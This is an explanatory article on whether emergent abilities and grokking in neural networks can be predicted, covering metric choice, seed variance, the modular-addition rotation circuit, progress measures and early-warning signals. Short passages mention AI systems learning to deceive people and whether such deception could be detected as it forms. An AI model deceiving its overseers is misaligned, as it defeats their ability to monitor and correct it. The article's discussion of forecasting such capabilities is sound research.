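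Schaeffer later found that continuous scores are not enough to make performance follow training computation closely. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, measuring how closely the score on each question followed computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer's probability with those of the other available options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The Brier score did not restore the relationship, and accuracy weakened it further.

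A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% but that of a wrong answer from 10% to 35%, its loss improves but its answer becomes wrong. Researchers who want to predict the score must therefore also predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

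### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Wei had already given a counterexample in which models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet and the cross-entropy loss itself bends sharply at a certain scale. The assumption of a smooth loss fails on this task, so rescoring cannot remove the bend.

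Du and colleagues found a similar pattern by plotting performance against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks at regular intervals. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

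For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. Neither score beat random guessing until the loss fell below the same threshold. For the word problems they reported only exact match, so the argument about metrics may still apply there.

These results support emergence in the sense of a long plateau followed by improvement, but they do not show a sudden leap. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. That threshold is specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

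Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance plays a part in these jumps. Training starts from random weights, and most studies train only one model of each size. They trained hundreds of small transformers, identical in design but with different starting weights, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually.

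A single series of models can hide this. If the chance of success were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, a researcher who trained one model at each size might see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher could repeat the experiment and find the threshold at a different size. In both experiments, the failed and successful models would really differ in ability.

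The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Networks with fewer than three layers never succeeded, and a successful group appeared abruptly at three layers. This suggests that the task requires a minimum size, well below the size at which most models succeed.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the experiment with two small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the final layers to random values 80 times and each time continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 500-million-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or more. The split also appeared in the loss. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored at about chance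 or better.

In this experiment, the lower group failed because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format also causes the jumps on MMLU that others have reported. If they are right, a sudden rise on MMLU may be weak evidence of what the models know. Du and colleagues, however, found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, and they suggest that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

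### The caveat and the headlines

Schaeffer and colleagues thought that previously reported emergent abilities "might likely be a mirage", but they wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities".

Some coverage went further. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, discussed the concern that a larger model might turn out to be unpredictable and malevolent, and attributed to Schaeffer the view that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". It added that people need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident, and quoted Schaeffer as saying "we should be able to see it coming". *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter published by the education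 company DeepLearning.AI, cited the paper and predicted that there would be "plenty of time to stop it" if AI systems learned to deceive people.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) covered the objections at greater length. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said that some jumps remain even under continuous metrics. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, noted that the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in this sense the abilities "are still unpredictable". Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored tasks on which they already knew that large models succeed. To predict a dangerous capability, a developer would have to choose a suitable continuous metric in advance and know what score corresponds to success.

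## Whether hidden progress lets a jump be predicted

Replacing exact match with a continuous score removes some of the jumps reported in language models, but it does not remove grokking, which appears even in test loss, a continuous measure. In the modular-addition networks that Nanda and colleagues trained, test loss stayed high for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and then dropped. They therefore looked for a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden change in performance and is causally linked to it. To find one, they first had to work out how the trained network adds.

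### How the network adds

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give their sum modulo 113. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, so k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and adds the angles for a and b using the identity

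cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only for the correct answer. For 100 + 20 the answer is 7, because 120 − 7 = 113, which makes exactly k turns. But a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer 7 has a total score of 5, and the wrong answer 8 has a total of about −2.

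These five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers deleted any one of them from the output, the loss rose significantly, but deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### What changes before test loss falls

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from this. They measure restricted loss by keeping only the five key frequencies in the output, which shows how well the rotation method would do on its own. They measure excluded loss on the training data by deleting only those frequencies. They expected memorised answers to survive the deletion because those answers would be spread over many frequencies. Excluded loss should therefore stay low while the network relies on memory and rise as it comes to rely on rotation.

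| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat, low | Flat, high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network increasingly uses rotation, even for the sums it has memorised. Test loss stays high while memorisation affects the output more than rotation does. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay removes the memorised part once the rotation circuit works, and test loss falls only during this cleanup.

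In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed a similar idea into a theory. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while generalising does not, so they proposed a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. They confirmed four new predictions of the theory. They also demonstrated "ungrokking", in which a network falls back from perfect to low test accuracy, and "semi-grokking", in which delayed generalisation is only partial. A theory can predict such kinds of behaviour without giving the training step at which a particular network will change.

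The argument about metrics still applies here in a weak form, because restricted and excluded loss are themselves scores computed from the network's outputs on the possible sums. But no standard score would have revealed the progress, and nobody could have designed these two without knowing which frequencies the network uses. Even the restricted loss curve is not perfectly smooth, and it bends when grokking begins.

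### Measurable progress and a forecast

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss began to fall, so the coming change was measurable long in advance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found hidden progress in a different task. Their networks were given strings of bits and had to determine whether a few hidden positions contained an odd number of ones. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that uses only two of the three correct positions does no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is getting closer.

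Such a network seems to learn gradually rather than search at random until it gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's random starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, in several settings, the average training signal already distinguishes the relevant positions at the start, and training then amplifies this small difference step by step. They also proved that, in a simplified network, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before success.

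In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues gave the networks new examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. A plateau can therefore hide progress even without memorisation, which brings the result closer to language models than modular addition is. The progress also appeared in the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which can be measured without knowing the relevant positions. They called these measurements preliminary and used them as evidence that the networks were not searching at random, but did not use them to forecast when a network would succeed.

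Nanda and colleagues were further from predicting the jump, because they took the five key frequencies from the finished network. Someone watching the same run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. They also acknowledged that their measures were specific to small networks on one task and had taken a lot of manual work. They lacked "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the change would come.

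Researchers also discussed online in 2022 whether sharp gains in capability can be predicted. One was unsure whether deception would be a single circuit or many. Another argued that observers might be able to watch a capability form if they knew what to look for. If one surprised them, they would probably find in retrospect that they had not known what to measure. The same contributor guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than the examples under discussion, but still thought a surprise possible. On this view, better measurement could prevent surprises, but developers must choose what to measure in advance, and an explanation available only afterwards cannot help them choose.

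### Early warnings of grokking

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) was an early attempt to find a warning signal in the training loss. Building on reports that grokking tends to accompany bursts of instability in training, it conjectured that oscillations in the loss during the first epochs hint at whether a network will grok later. The conjecture does not cover when grokking will happen.

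Later work has proposed many signals that change before test accuracy does, but a signal that changes early does not necessarily predict grokking. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how many units in a network had organised themselves around the same mathematical pattern. An earlier version of the paper presented such a signal as the earliest available predictor of circuit formation, but the revised version withdraws that claim. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training data before it grokked, and on average memorisation also came before the proposed signal. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will therefore appear to give advance warning. The timing of the signal was also only weakly correlated with the timing of grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would mean that the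 runs grokked in exactly the order in which the signal appeared.

Some internal measures change too late to predict a jump. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked how many independent directions a network uses to represent its input numbers. In one type of network, the count was still falling more than 10,000 steps after test accuracy had risen.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposed a signal that appears much longer before grokking. The same network is updated on training batch A and then batch B, and separately on B and then A. The signal measures how far apart the resulting weights are, which indicates curvature in the loss. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest run, it rose at step 3,000 and the network grokked at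 step 115,000.

That lead is long, but it does not show when grokking will happen. In three runs with the same settings on a second task, which involves nested brackets, the alarm went off at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and grokking followed at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively. The run with the earliest alarm was therefore the last to grok. Xu fits a formula that relates the lead to the time of grokking, but that time is unknown until grokking happens. The signal may also produce false alarms. The alarm rule requires a tenfold rise and a minimum level, and in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic the signal grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok.

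In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a network would grok from its spectral entropy. This measure is high when the network's internal activity varies about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In ten runs on modular addition, it fell markedly an average of 1,020 steps before the network grokked. The researchers fitted a formula for the time remaining until grokking to nine runs and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each run. The average error was 3.2%, but only at the last step before grokking. For an individual run, the 95% interval was about ±6,000 steps, while grokking occurred at step 14,360 on average. They also fitted the formula after all ten runs were complete. In a different type of network, entropy collapsed but grokking never followed.

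In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested a rule for predicting grokking and reported both its lead time and its false alarms. They recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a simple model of how these changed over a short stretch of training. The rule raises an alarm when the fitted model's error exceeds ten times its usual level in two successive stretches. In 17 new runs, it caught four of the five that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also raised an alarm in six of the 12 that did not. A looser rule caught all five but gave 11 false alarms, while a stricter one caught only two and gave three false alarms. On another set of runs, the main rule caught none of those that grokked.

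Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, got better results by combining several signals. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the combined forecast gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, without false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. In new runs, with predictions registered in advance, the warning was 18,000 steps. But the warnings failed when the forecaster had learned only from ordinary runs and Howe changed the training method. On arithmetic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised.

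These results make grokking partly predictable under familiar conditions, but they are less useful to a developer who changes the training recipe from one model to the next.

### Forecasting an ability in language models

Howe then tested a forecast in small language models using induction heads, a circuit in which the part that records the preceding token forms before the whole circuit works. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting weights. The models acquired the circuit's ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early part formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the order in which it formed across the runs matched the order in which the ability appeared almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of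 warning, so in practice it detected the change as it happened.

Howe forecast that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, a 300-step window about a sixth as wide as the spread between runs. Howe then publicly registered the rule before training new networks to test it. For comparison, he also trained networks that could not acquire the ability, for example because their training text contained no repetition.

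| Test | Rule fixed before training | Ability appeared within the forecast window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, runs not used for calibration | No | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition in the text | Yes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | Yes | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Howe revised the rule after trying to break it. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Under the revised rule, the ability should appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This adapts to slower or faster training but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the window is about 1,400 steps wide, not much narrower than the spread among the original 30 runs.

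In a second test, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without repetition. The early part of the circuit then formed in all ten networks that could not acquire the ability, and the original alarm went off falsely in every one. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. A partly formed circuit is therefore ambiguous evidence of a coming ability if the formed part also has other uses.

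In three families of publicly available language models, Howe again found that the early part formed first. After 1 billion tokens of training, one OLMo-2 model had this part but not the ability, which was present by the next relevant checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. Checkpoints this far apart, from single runs, can confirm the order of events but can't test a prediction of when the ability will appear.

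Howe does not claim that the method works for the largest models. The method requires a known precursor, and researchers have not identified one for most capabilities of concern. Companies also usually train a large model only once, so they have no repeated runs to calibrate a forecast and no comparison models in which the capability cannot form.

Some evidence suggests that other abilities develop similarly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied tasks such as copying strings, completing patterns and working out which person in a sentence receives something. Each ability appeared abruptly when the model learned which parts of the text to attend to, at a training step that varied with the starting weights. When the researchers inserted the learned attention pattern into an earlier version of the same model, the ability appeared sooner.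 This supports a causal link, but a developer who has only the earlier version does not yet have the pattern to insert.

The same study found that larger models acquire these abilities more often and at earlier steps. If a developer trains models of several sizes for the same number of steps, the smaller ones may stop before the change and the larger ones after it. An abrupt change during training would then look like a threshold in model size. Forecasting that threshold is a separate problem from forecasting when the change will happen within one run. Howe points to work on forecasting the threshold by Hu and colleagues, who measure performance at much finer resolution, and by Snell and colleagues, who train existing models further on the task in question (finetuning).
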